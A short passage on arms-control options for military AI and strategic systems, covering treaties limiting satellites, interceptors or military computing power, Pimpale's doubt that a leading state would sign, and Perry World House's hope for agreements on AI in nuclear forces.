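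A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one, because only the lagging state would benefit. Perry World House is somewhat more hopeful about agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces, where it thinks cooperation may be easier than elsewhere in AI or nuclear policy.
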